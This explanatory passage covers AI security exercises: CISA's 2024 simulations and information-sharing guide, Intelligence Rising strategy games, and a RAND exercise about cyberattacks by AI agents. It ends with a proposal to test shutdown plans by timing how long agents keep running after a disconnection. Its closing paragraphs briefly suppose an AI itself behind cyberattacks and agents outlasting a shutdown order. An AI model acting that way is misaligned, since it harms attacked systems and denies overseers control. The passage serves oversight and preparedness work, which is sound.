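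The main official AI exercises so far have been smaller. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to a simulated AI security incident. A second exercise that September, in San Francisco, had about 150 participants and simulated an attack on an AI system at a financial company. CISA used both to write a guide to sharing information, which it published in January 2025. The guide explains whom to contact and what to tell them, but sharing is voluntary and the guide doesn't require anyone to shut down a system.

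Other exercises have been about strategy. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies over several imaginary years. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described 43 of these games in 2024 and reported that races between players were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation. Their evidence is the organisers' observations, and players who lose nothing by slowing down may cooperate more readily than real companies. In another exercise, which RAND described in 2025, participants played senior American officials facing cyberattacks by AI agents. They struggled to decide how to respond before they knew whether a foreign government, criminals or the AI itself was responsible.

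That uncertainty affects California's plan less, because suspending a model can be right no matter who is directing the model. But these exercises mostly tested discussion, and a shutdown order also depends on machinery that works. If evaluators test the containment plans, as the report proposes, they could disconnect a real but unimportant service without warning its operators and measure how long the last agent keeps running. Publishing the times, with a deadline for repairing whatever failed, would make it harder for officials to set the findings aside as they did after Cygnus.
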